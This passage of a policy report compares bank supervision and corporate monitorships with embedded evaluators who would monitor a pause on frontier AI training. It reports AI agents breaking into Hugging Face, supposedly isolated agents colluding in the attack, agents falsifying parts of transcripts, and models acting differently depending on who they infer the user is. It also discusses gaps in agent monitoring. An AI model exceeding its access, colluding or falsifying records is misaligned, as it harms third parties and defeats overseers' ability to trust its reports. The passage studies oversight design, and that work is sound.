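But examiners had seen enough to act much earlier. In November 2021 they sent SVB six findings about its liquidity and considered lowering its governance rating. They held back, partly because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before, and did not lower the rating until August 2022. Under the Fed's rules, a rating that low normally led to a memorandum of understanding. Staff spent more than seven months drafting one, passing versions among the San Francisco Fed, the Fed's Board in Washington and the California regulator and waiting to see whether the next examinations would add anything, and had not finished it when SVB failed.

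On 1 December 2022 the team sent senior officials a memo about how SVB would cope with a recession. Customers had already taken out $49 billion that year, and the team warned that SVB would face heavy losses if it had to sell bonds to pay them. The bank collapsed in more or less this way three months later.

The Fed concluded that its supervisors had been "too deliberative" and too keen on consensus. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting, though no formal policy required this. In 2021 supervisors warned SVB to expect a memorandum about its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers wouldn't support it.

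### The London Whale

JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts. The trader who placed many of the bets, nicknamed the London Whale, worked for the bank's chief investment office, which was supposed to invest spare deposits. None of the roughly 100 examiners at JPMorgan sat with that office in New York or London.

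A Senate subcommittee investigated and reported in March 2013 that the bank had left the portfolio out of its regular reports to the OCC. Examiners didn't notice when some monthly reports on the investment office stopped arriving in early 2012. They learned how big the bets were from newspapers in April, and at first accepted the bank's reassurances.

They had received warnings, though. The office exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. In January the bank told the OCC that it had breached a limit on its value at risk, an estimate of what it could lose on a bad day. It also said that a new formula would soon cut the office's figure by 44%, and nobody at the OCC asked why. In 2010 examiners had told the office to document its investment decisions better, but the head of the office objected and the OCC never followed up. The New York Fed had planned or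 recommended examinations of the office between 2008 and 2010 but, according to the Fed's inspector general, never carried them out.

In 2011 JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, also stopped sending OCC examiners the investment bank's daily profit figures for a time, although the OCC had a right to them. The OCC had to ask the bank to resume sending them, and it didn't use its power to punish the bank. It issued a public order over the trades in January 2013, eight months after the bank itself announced the losses.

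### Complaints of capture at the New York Fed

Examiners who depend on a bank's staff for information and see them every day may come to think like them. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why it had missed the warning signs of the financial crisis. Supervisors told him about a culture in which people deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their bosses. One said that colleagues began to show signs of capture within weeks of arriving at a bank.

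Carmen Segarra made a similar complaint after the New York Fed sent her to examine Goldman Sachs in late 2011. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and says her superiors pressed her to change that finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months, citing her performance. It denied going easy on Goldman. A judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014 without deciding who was right about the policy.

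Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on that September. In one recording, a supervisor called a Goldman deal with a Spanish bank "legal but shady". The team questioned Goldman about the deal, and some members later worried they had been too aggressive. Segarra's account is one side of an employment dispute, but this part doesn't depend on her word.

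### Rotation, waiting periods and outside review

Agencies have tried several remedies for capture, including rotating staff. The OCC and the Fed rotate the heads of their large-bank teams, typically after about five years, and the nuclear regulator moves its resident inspectors after seven. The 1986 blitz suggests that newcomers can be effective even if they don't know the company, as does *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues. It studied banks that state and federal examiners took turns inspecting, and found that the federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as the state examiners.

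Silicon Valley Bank shows the drawbacks of rotating examiners. The team of examiners that took over in 2021 needed months to learn about the bank and was reluctant to contradict its predecessors' good rating so soon. A new team helps only if it feels free to form its own judgment from the evidence it gathers.

Waiting periods are meant to keep examiners from going easy on a bank in the hope of a job there. Since 2005, federal law has barred a bank's senior examiner from working there for a year after leaving the agency, and the Fed has used a broader definition of senior examiner since 2017. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't stop former colleagues from sharing confidential information. In 2014 a Goldman employee who had recently left the New York Fed obtained confidential documents from someone who still worked there, and Goldman later paid New York State $50 million over it. It also isn't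 clear that hoping for a job makes examiners lenient. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found in 2014 that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was tough, perhaps because banks then wanted people who understood the rules.

Outside review has been disappointing where the reviewers weren't independent of the work they reviewed. The Fed's Board grades each regional Fed's supervision every year. In 2022 it rated the San Francisco Fed's oversight of large banks "Strong", its top grade, and praised the ability of the team at SVB. Board staff had taken part in the decisions about SVB that they were grading. Regional staff also had a reason not to disagree with Board staff, who would later grade them.

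In 2013 the OCC brought in outside reviewers from the agencies that supervise banks in Australia, Canada and Singapore. They questioned whether examiners needed to work inside banks full-time. Examiners can review much of a bank's information in their own offices, where they don't have to socialize with the bank's staff. A halt monitor has less choice about where to work, because unreleased models and weights shouldn't leave the developer's building.

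### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Fed has recently drawn a different lesson from SVB. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, thinks examiners spend too much time on paperwork and too little on whether a bank could fail. In late October 2025 the Fed published principles that direct staff to find material financial risks and get them fixed early. It then began to review every open finding about banks' safety. According to JD Supra's *Regulatory Realignment* (2026), the aim was to convert findings that didn't meet the new standard into non-binding observations.

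Bowman (2026) told Congress in June, in *Supervision and regulation*, that many of the old findings cited gaps in procedure or documents. Bowman also described a plan for regulators to replace subjective judgements of management with measurable factors when rating individual banks.

In October 2025 Bowman told Fed staff that the Board's supervision division would shrink by about 30%, to around 350 people, by the end of 2026. Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, reports a further plan to organise supervision into five regions and to let banks grow larger before tougher standards apply.

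The OCC has made similar changes. In October 2025 it and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed to limit formal findings mostly to legal violations and practices that could do material financial harm. From January 2026 the OCC also stopped requiring a fixed set of examination work at community banks.

In a July 2026 speech published by the Federal Reserve, Bowman said that "more findings do not equal better supervision". That was true at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), where the 31 findings did little good. Most concerned governance and computer systems. The Fed's Office of Inspector General had also criticised this balance, and its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance to make large-bank supervisors consider financial indicators as well as forward-looking risks. In March 2026 the Fed hired an outside firm to study the failure again. *Bowman calls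 for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report* (Campbell, 2026) reports that, according to Bowman, the early results support new reporting practices for supervisors.

But the 2023 review also blamed thin staffing, a higher asset threshold that delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years, and pressure to gather more proof before acting. The new policies repeat the first two and could easily bring back the third. In November 2025, the Fed changed its ratings for large banking companies so that a company with a single deficient rating can still count as "well managed". SVB's parent company had one deficient rating, for governance, so it would have qualified in August 2022. The change also removed the presumption that such a rating leads to enforcement action, and that presumption had prompted the work on SVB's memorandum.

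A narrow focus on material harm would work especially badly for monitoring a halt, because a documentation gap such as a missing log entry may be the only visible sign of a secret training run.

### Making a resident team act in time

Examiners at SVB and JPMorgan had full legal access, and they had important evidence months before SVB collapsed and JPMorgan's losses became public. More access would have helped a little at JPMorgan, but both teams mainly lacked a point at which somebody had to act.

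If the developer in the earlier example hid 5% of its computing during a halt for seven months, as long as the Fed took to draft SVB's memorandum, it could perform about 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than three times the lower limit of 10<sup>25</sup>.

Bank supervisors have reason to be careful with public orders, because depositors who hear that regulators are worried about a bank may panic and bring it down. A halt team wouldn't have that excuse, since suspending a computing job for three days has no such effect.

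The halt order could therefore make it take effort to continue a job rather than to stop it. At SVB, staff had to build a consensus before acting against the bank. Under a halt order, an unexplained job could stop automatically at a deadline unless one named official signed a statement explaining why it should continue. The official would sometimes be wrong, but everyone would know who had decided and when.

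The team should also list possible training runs separately from late forms and incomplete staff records, so that nobody has to find the one dangerous item among 31. The order's rule on unexplained gaps in the records should also cover missing reports, since the gap in JPMorgan's reports went unnoticed for weeks. A core team could stay for two or three years to learn the developer's systems. A second team, from outside the agency, could arrive unannounced a few times a year and reach its own conclusions before reading the core team's.

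Some examiners will still disagree with their superiors, as Segarra did. An examiner who thinks a job is forbidden training should be able to send that view and the evidence straight to the judge, under seal, without the team head's permission.

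## What embedded evaluators at AI developers can see and stop

Since March 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let in embedded evaluators, private researchers who see only what the company agrees to show them. No AI developer has the equivalent of a bank examiner on site, who works for the government and can call on its powers. The evaluators' visits are the closest anyone has come to testing the monitoring that a halt would need.

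### The first assessments

In March 2026 one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. Charnock and colleagues, who reviewed the visit in a paper for the research institute GovAI, report that the testing exposed several weaknesses Anthropic hadn't known about. One had left some of the agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. METR called another "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know the company's infrastructure, so an evaluator testing the model from outside would probably have missed it.

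The visit covered only a small part of what a halt monitor would need to see. METR's account doesn't mention any test of what staff did once the system raised an alarm, and it leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission.

The next assessment followed a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the team planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited it back twice, once to clear up questions about the data and once to supply a fuller set. The three visits took six days in all, between late July and mid-August.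 The team found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that roughly 700 of them had joined the attack.

OpenAI set the dates that the team could investigate. The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans for fixing the problem. Charnock and colleagues point out that the evaluators also couldn't question the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people had at most 18 working days on site between them, so to read every transcript, each would have had to finish about 70 very long ones a day. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

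The team found that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This is particularly worrying for a halt, and it is another reason for a monitor to check the company's records against separate power and network readings.

In October METR reported on a further exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing how the company monitors its agents and also found new weaknesses. Outsiders have now found new weaknesses at both companies within weeks of arriving, so a halt monitor shouldn't assume that nothing has happened just because a developer's alarms haven't gone off.

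### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to make embedded evaluation permanent. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the evaluators would get access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish what they found. They would have desks, company laptops and no fixed end date. Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

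Amodei reserved the right to redact material such as trade secrets and information that could help an attacker, but not findings that merely made Anthropic look bad. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a company that starts by reserving that right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong in the case of a halt, because a judge could read the full report while the public read a redacted one. Chiodo's other complaints apply more directly. He thinks auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents can be as useless as none. He also expects evaluators who go for Friday drinks with the staff to find it hard to criticise them.

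Six days after Amodei's pledge, more than 100 people signed an open letter about what such arrangements should include, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

- A developer shouldn't own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on their findings. Evaluators should have full control over what they write.
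- Each developer should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak to the company's board without going through managers. Redaction should be quick and limited to a few interests, such as security and customers' privacy.
- Evaluators should have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will survive an unflattering report.
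- Their access should equal that of the company's own highly privileged staff, including private conversations with employees.

Several signatories run evaluation organisations and would get more work if developers agreed, although the conditions also restrict how they could earn money from it. None of the five conditions would let an evaluator stop anything.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

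OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November and presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI didn't mention Altman's broader promise in the announcement.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has the most detailed published terms. Six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. The team will examine whether training rewarded models for working covertly against the company, whether hard tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

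METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using samples of the saved versions of the model and records from the run. It can choose its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on another test of the company's monitoring. Having outsiders examine a frontier training run from the inside is unusually close to what a halt would require. But OpenAI selected the run, whereas someone monitoring a halt would mainly look for runs that the company hadn't mentioned.

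Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may be useful, but its role is more like a supplier's than an inspector's.

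The fourth organisation is Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory. In August its researchers reported that leading models behave differently depending on who they infer the user is, and tend to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. The written reasoning of newer models no longer shows that they have recognised the user. The effects were small on average, but a monitor testing a halted company's models should probably hide who is asking.

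The restrictions on Apollo's reports are tighter than Altman's promise suggested. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

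OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all. None of the four has access to Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work.

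OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI is right that no official standard exists, and it had no legal obligation to let anyone in. But the criticism is also fair, because Altman had promised access like an employee's, and employees aren't normally limited to speaking with approved colleagues or barred from reading their messages.

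These interview rules would be a serious problem during a halt. If an engineer who isn't on the list wants to tell an evaluator about a secret training run, the evaluator has to involve the company, which then learns who is talking. If the evaluator hears the story anyway, the evaluator can't publish it until the company confirms it or other proof turns up.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An engineer at OpenAI would have another reason to hesitate. In *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*, Washenko (2026) reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed three researchers over information that allegedly went to an outside AI safety group. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They feared that the company's handling of the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak freely, and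 they urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside evaluators.

In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more detail. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

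OpenAI says an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It hasn't published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, researchers there now know that they can be dismissed after contact with an invited evaluator, and may not know which conversations would break the policies.

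Existing law only partly protects staff who report dangers. California's SB 53 covers certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone in the company with authority to deal with it, but it doesn't list private evaluators among the recipients. A halt order should therefore let any employee or contractor give the monitor any document, whatever their confidentiality agreement says. It should also make retaliation a breach of the order, and require the company to show a judge its reasons before it dismisses anyone who has spoken to the monitor. The monitor could keep a sealed list of those people. The company would submit every proposed dismissal of technical staff, and the judge would check the names against the list, so the company couldn't learn who was on it merely by asking which dismissals needed approval.

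### Duration, disclosure and escalation

Developers and evaluators have so far negotiated each visit separately. Charnock and colleagues set out the main choices both sides face and recommend what a developer should agree to now.

An evaluation visit can last a fixed time, run until the evaluators have answered their questions, or continue indefinitely. A fixed visit is easy to plan but may be too short, as the two days at OpenAI were. Because developers change their models and safeguards so often, the GovAI paper recommends a continuous presence, with extra investigations after serious incidents. To limit capture, the evaluators' colleagues outside the company could review the findings.

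Where a continuous presence isn't possible, evaluators could visit on a schedule, in response to particular events or without warning. Surprise visits are hard to arrange for outsiders who need vetting, escorts and special laptops. A resident team would already have these, so it could make surprise checks within the building with little extra effort.

Disclosure ranges from total secrecy to a detailed report. Charnock and his co-authors want detailed reports at least every quarter, with evaluators deciding what goes in and saying whether any redaction affected their conclusions. They warn that exit clauses, which may persuade a nervous developer to take part, may also let it block publication if the results are bad. Quarterly reports would be enough to tell the public how a halt was going, but a judge would need to hear about a hidden run much sooner.

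The escalation process would need to change most in a halt. The GovAI paper suggests that evaluators take their findings to a named senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and to the government only in exceptional cases. This makes sense when companies take part voluntarily, since they might refuse if every problem went straight to officials. But a company under a halt order has to take part, and its senior managers may have approved any secret run the monitor finds. Each internal step would give them time to hide it. The monitor should therefore go to the judge first and tell the company once doing so no longer puts the evidence at risk.

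An appendix to the paper suggests that embedded evaluators could also check whether developers keep future promises to slow down. Developers might promise to limit the compute they use for training or for answering questions, the release of models, or the use of AI to speed up AI research. These limits cover most of what a halt order would. The appendix leaves the idea to future work, and nobody has tried it yet.

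### Who should employ the supervisors

Wills would give supervision to a government agency that could delay releases, demand changes and revoke licences. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, proposes a lighter version that would use the existing evaluators. The government would insist that developers let these evaluators in, both to investigate incidents and to station a few people there permanently. They would read Slack, look through logs, question executives and have the phone number of an official who could intervene.

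Leicht prefers private organisations for several reasons. The government lacks the expertise, and its agencies are still fighting over who controls AI policy, so a team built in one department could be sidelined if another won. Private evaluators also know the companies' culture, while company staff might go quiet if government agents joined their conversations. Leicht also thinks putting officials inside private companies would give the state too much power.

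The evaluators would have almost no authority of their own. If they found something alarming, the White House would call the company, which would probably comply for fear of the consequences of refusing. Leicht admits that this is an objectionable way to govern, and would prefer a statute. It could be fast, as the Fable 5 episode showed. But the White House could also lift a halt with a phone call, and nobody outside would know whether it did so because the danger had passed or because the company had gained political favor.

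Leicht also accepts that developers may capture evaluators, but expects evaluators to become tougher once the government requires developers to let them in. The record of bank examiners is discouraging, because they had a legal right to be inside the banks and supervisors at the New York Fed still described colleagues deferring to the banks within weeks.

ARI, the advocacy group whose emergency order was discussed earlier, prefers federal employees. It illustrates its plan with a fictional developer, Unicorn AI, which must accept a standing team of 10 to 12 examiners. Separate government specialists test each new model for up to 30 days before the company may use it internally. When the specialists find that a model is better at hacking than Unicorn had thought, the examiners send a formal letter, and Unicorn has seven days to respond with a plan. Unicorn's own published safety framework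 forbids it from using the model internally in the meantime.

In the story, Unicorn tells the government every quarter how much of its research is done by AI agents, and the examiners file their own estimate. A large difference between the two needs an explanation. A monitor could use the same method for computing during a halt, by estimating each week's total before seeing the company's figure.

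The rest of the plan is less suited to a halt. It checks finished models and deliberately doesn't license training runs, the main thing a halt order would forbid. The team is also small: twelve examiners could staff two desks day and night, with only two people left for everything else. That may be enough to follow a company's safety work, but not to watch all of its chips.

A sensible compromise would be to hire the private evaluators' engineers and have them report to a judge or an agency. Leicht is probably right that the private evaluators have the expertise, but an official has to be able to act on what the engineers find without waiting for instructions from the White House.

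### The case for stop authority

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a person who can only warn doesn't have control. They say control requires someone who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to change the outcome, and who has to answer for failing to do so. At present, evaluators check what AI developers build, but nobody outside a developer has clear authority to stop it. A supervisor would need financial independence from the company, a known route for disagreements and the power to stop work.

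Independent funding is necessary but not sufficient, as the Hugging Face investigation shows. METR took no fee from OpenAI, although it accepted free use of AI models worth about $400,000 for its experiments, and it still depended on the company for access. METR says it was conscious that its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator who needs another invitation has a reason to be tactful even if someone else funds the work. A halt monitor paid from the court-controlled account proposed earlier would be safer, provided the company also couldn't end the monitor's access.

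Known escalation steps matter much more when a company disagrees or officials hesitate than when the company cooperates. Anthropic, which was cooperating, fixed one of its monitoring gaps in a day, apparently without a formal procedure. Stock exchanges set in advance how far prices must fall before trading stops, so that nobody has to decide in a panic. Rosenbacke and colleagues use this as one of their models, and the approach is well suited to handling an unexplained computing job.

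The argument for stop authority is mainly about time. The ten thousand unexplained chips from the first section, running at the speed assumed earlier, would perform

10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400 × 14 ≈ 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

in the 14 days it might take to confirm a suspicion and get a judge's order. That is nearly half of a 10<sup>25</sup> limit, and almost five times an amount that could be plenty for further training. A monitor with the power to suspend the job could prevent nearly all of it.

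The monitor will sometimes suspend jobs by mistake. Suspending ten thousand chips for three days, at $3 an hour each, would waste about $2.2 million of computing. That is a lot for a false alarm, but a large developer could afford it. Cutting off customers would be more serious, particularly if a hospital or an emergency service relied on the model. The monitor's power to suspend jobs should therefore cover only those that the company hasn't registered or can't explain, and each suspension should lapse after a few days unless the technically trained master from the earlier proposal extends it.

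A monitor with this power might also be reluctant to use it, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were reluctant to use theirs. The requirement that someone answer for not acting is therefore as important as the power itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want proof that a stop works, because one that nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". In the first week of a halt, the monitor could suspend a harmless job and time how long the chips took to go idle.

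A developer could grant stop authority by contract, without waiting for a new law. Rosenbacke and his co-authors treat this as a step between publishing who holds each power and writing the arrangement into statute. But a contract lasts only as long as the company has an interest in keeping it, and Apollo's contract runs for four months. The authority for a halt has to come from a court order or a statute.

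### What evaluators could verify today

If a judge ordered a halt this month and sent in the existing evaluators with their existing terms, they could check some of it.

| Part of the halt | Relevant work so far | What they could verify now |
|---|---|---|
| Research by AI agents | Tests of agent monitoring at both companies; METR's reviews of Anthropic's automated research | Whether monitoring has serious gaps, but not that agents have stopped |
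| Further training | METR's planned study of one reinforcement learning run | What happened in a run that the company disclosed |
| Large training runs | No embedded count of a developer's total computing | Very little without meters and job logs |
| Research on better methods | Interviews with approved staff | Only what those staff were willing to say |
| Moving weights, staff or chips | None in the published assessments | Almost nothing |

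Embedded evaluators are strongest on AI agents, because that is what developers have asked them to study, and weakest on the physical and financial records that would expose a hidden run. Better access might not solve this immediately. METR has found that developers vary in how thoroughly they track their own internal use of compute, so some may not know exactly how all their chips were used in the past week.

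More staff would also help. Apollo's six people worked for four months, a total of two person-years. The 40-person team costed earlier would do that much work in less than three weeks.

None of these evaluators could enforce a halt. If Apollo or METR found a forbidden run at OpenAI, they could warn the company, publish what their agreements allowed and perhaps refuse to continue their work, but the published terms give neither of them the power to stop the run.

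## Testing whether a monitored company is obeying

A monitor with good engineers, full access and the power to suspend a computing job still has to judge whether the company is obeying. Corporate monitors make a similar judgement at the end of each assignment, when they certify that the company has an adequate compliance programme. That certificate is a weaker assurance than it appears, and some companies have broken the rules while being monitored.

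### From work plan to certificate

A monitor begins by writing a work plan that lists the documents, interviews and tests for the first review. The company and the prosecutors comment on the plan. After the first review, the monitor recommends changes. The company normally has to make them, although it can object that one is too burdensome and propose another way to get the same result. The monitor then conducts one or more follow-up reviews to test whether the changes work, and either certifies the company's compliance programme or declines to.

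Deadlines vary, but many settlements over foreign bribery have used limits close to these:

| Stage | Latest day after the monitor's appointment |
|---|---|
| Monitor submits the work plan | 60 |
| First review begins | 120 |
| Monitor reports and recommends changes | 270 |
| Company has made the changes | 420 |
| First follow-up review begins | 450 |
| Monitor certifies the programme | About a month before the term ends, often after three years |

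The AI developer in the earlier example would have passed its limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP before the work plan was due.

The certificate usually states that the company's programme to prevent and detect violations is reasonably designed and implemented. This matches Morford's 2008 memo, under which monitors were to judge whether a company had adopted an ethics and compliance programme and made it work. A good programme makes crime less likely, but having one doesn't prove that nobody committed a crime.

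Monitors check individual transactions, usually by sampling. Suppose a company made 10,000 payments to sales agents in a year, and five of them were bribes. A monitor who checked 200 payments at random would have a 98% chance of missing any particular bribe, and about a 90% chance (0.98<sup>5</sup>) of missing all five. A monitor who missed them all could honestly certify the company's controls. Missing a few bribes may be acceptable if the aim is to make bribery rarer, but a single training run can cause a halt to fail.

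### Whether monitored companies break fewer laws

In *Out of Site, Out of Mind?*, Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023) studied 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that the Justice Department made with listed companies between 2001 and 2019. Of these, 59 required a monitor. The researchers counted 8,820 violations by the companies from 2000 to 2019 in Violation Tracker, a database of penalties compiled by the nonprofit Good Jobs First. Breaches of employment law made up 37% and environmental breaches 25%.

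They then compared how violations changed at companies with and without a monitor:

effect = (monitored companies during the agreement − the same companies before) − (unmonitored companies during the agreement − the same companies before)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as a general crackdown on corporate crime. The researchers measured violations on a logarithmic scale and adjusted for each company's size, debts and profits. Their estimates ran from −0.193 to −0.288, or 18% to 25% fewer violations while the monitor was on site. They found no statistically significant difference between the groups after the monitor left.

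The paper converts this 18% to 25% reduction into 8 to 12 fewer violations per company, which seems too many. It applies the percentage to the average company's 46 violations over all 20 years, although the effect lasted only as long as the monitorship. If the violations were spread evenly, a company would commit about six during a typical 31-month monitorship, so the reduction would be between one and one and a half violations.

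The main difficulty is that prosecutors don't assign monitors at random. They tended to put monitors in companies with bigger penalties and fewer independent directors, and were about 20 percentage points less likely to require one if a company had reported its own wrongdoing. A company in serious trouble might clean itself up even without a monitor, so researchers could wrongly credit the monitor for the improvement.

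Gallo and colleagues tested whether selection could explain the fall in violations. Violations had followed similar trends in the two groups before the agreements. The estimated fall was 23% to 25% when the researchers matched companies of similar size, with similar penalties and boards, and about 18%, with weaker statistical support, when they matched agreements with similar wording. They also calculated that unmeasured differences between the groups would have to matter at least twice as much as the measured ones to explain the whole effect. This makes selection a less likely explanation, though prosecutors may still have known things about these companies that aren't in any database.

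Recorded violations may also have fallen because other agencies relax when they know a company has a monitor, and so catch fewer violations. The researchers tested this with inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency and found no statistically significant change. But among companies the agency had inspected at least once, they estimated that monitored companies had roughly 23% fewer inspections, a drop almost as large as the fall in violations. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out either chance or the possibility that agencies relaxed.

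To see how monitors might affect companies, the researchers measured how often executives used words related to ethics and compliance when answering analysts' questions about earnings. Such language rose by 24% to 28% while a monitor was present. The estimate for the period after the monitor left is slightly higher but less certain, so it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the improvement faded. Executives can also learn to talk about compliance faster than they learn to practise it, so an increase in such language may not mean that a company is obeying.

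The researchers estimated that a monitorship cost $30 million to $50 million on average, or about 2% of the companies' average net income. They also found that monitored companies spent less on research during the monitorship, relative to the others, and patented less after it ended. Patent applications fell by about 43% and the stock market value of the companies' patents fell by 56%, though both results are statistically weak. (The paper's text says 43 fewer patents, but the underlying estimate works out to about 43%.) An AI developer under a halt is supposed to do less research, so a fall during the monitorship would be no objection. A fall that continued afterwards would be a drawback if the government had meant the halt to be temporary.

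The lack of a lasting effect matters less for a halt than for an ordinary monitorship. Prosecutors use monitors to reform a company, whereas a halt only requires the company to obey while the order is in force. A government could accept that obedience will end when the monitor leaves, provided the monitor stays until the order ends.

The averages are much harder to apply to a halt. The study measured the number of violations, not the likelihood of committing any, although a summary of an earlier version published by Chicago Booth, the business school where Tomy works, says that monitors "decreased the likelihood of further illegal conduct" by 18% to 25%. A company that underpays its workers four times instead of five has improved by 20%, but a developer that carries out one forbidden training run during a halt has failed, however well it treats its workers.

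The result also held when the researchers left out violations of the same type as the original offence. This suggests that monitors' influence extends beyond that type of offence, but the paper doesn't separately report whether the original type became rarer. The database includes only violations that an agency discovered and punished, so a company that got better at hiding its violations would appear to have reformed.

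### Siemens and the resellers in China

Siemens, the German engineering company, pleaded guilty in December 2008 to breaking American rules on accounting controls and records. Investigators had found more than $1 billion in bribes to foreign officials. Siemens (2008) reported total fines and penalties of about €1 billion and announced that Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister, would be its monitor.

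Waigel made 114 recommendations in his first report, and in October 2011 he concluded that Siemens had carried out all of them. By then the company had a large compliance department, and in 2014 the head of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development praised its leading role in fighting bribery.

Outsiders couldn't check Waigel's conclusion because the Justice Department, Siemens and Waigel all opposed publishing his four reports. The department argued that future monitors would learn less if companies expected publication, and Siemens said its anti-bribery measures were partly trade secrets. The investigative news organisation 100Reporters sued the department and won the reports' release, but most of the text was blacked out, including all 114 recommendations.

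According to Meng-Lin Liu, a former compliance officer at Siemens's healthcare business in China, one of Waigel's recommendations was that the company review how it checked its business partners, particularly resellers. These resellers bought medical scanners from Siemens and sold them to Chinese state hospitals. A reseller can charge a hospital far more than it paid and use the difference to bribe the officials who placed the order.

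A Siemens review team began work in November 2009 and interviewed Liu the next month. Its January 2010 report noted that hospitals were choosing resellers they trusted and assigning them to Siemens, and that some resellers had once been hospitals' own purchasing departments. The report also mentioned that Siemens was reconsidering a 2008 decision to exempt some resellers from the company's vetting system.

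In June 2010, two senior compliance officers confirmed that exemption in a memo. It covered three of the four ways Siemens worked with these resellers. In a footnote on one of the three, they admitted they couldn't rule out "other dealings under the table" between the reseller and the hospital.

Siemens had conducted the review Waigel asked for. As 100Reporters argues, the company could therefore satisfy the wording of his recommendation while the risky resellers still escaped vetting. A Chinese court later convicted a hospital president of taking bribes. He had confessed that, in the year Waigel finished as monitor, a Siemens manager offered him 2 million yuan (about $300,000) to help Siemens products win bids.

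Siemens told 100Reporters that it has an extensive programme to prevent, identify and eliminate corruption, and that it stops working with distributors when it finds misconduct. It called its compliance system "adequately conceived" and pointed to Waigel's favourable final assessment. It also denies firing Liu, who lost his job after raising these concerns, and says he signed a mutual agreement to leave. Liu sued for retaliation, but American courts dismissed the case because the whistleblower law he relied on didn't apply abroad.

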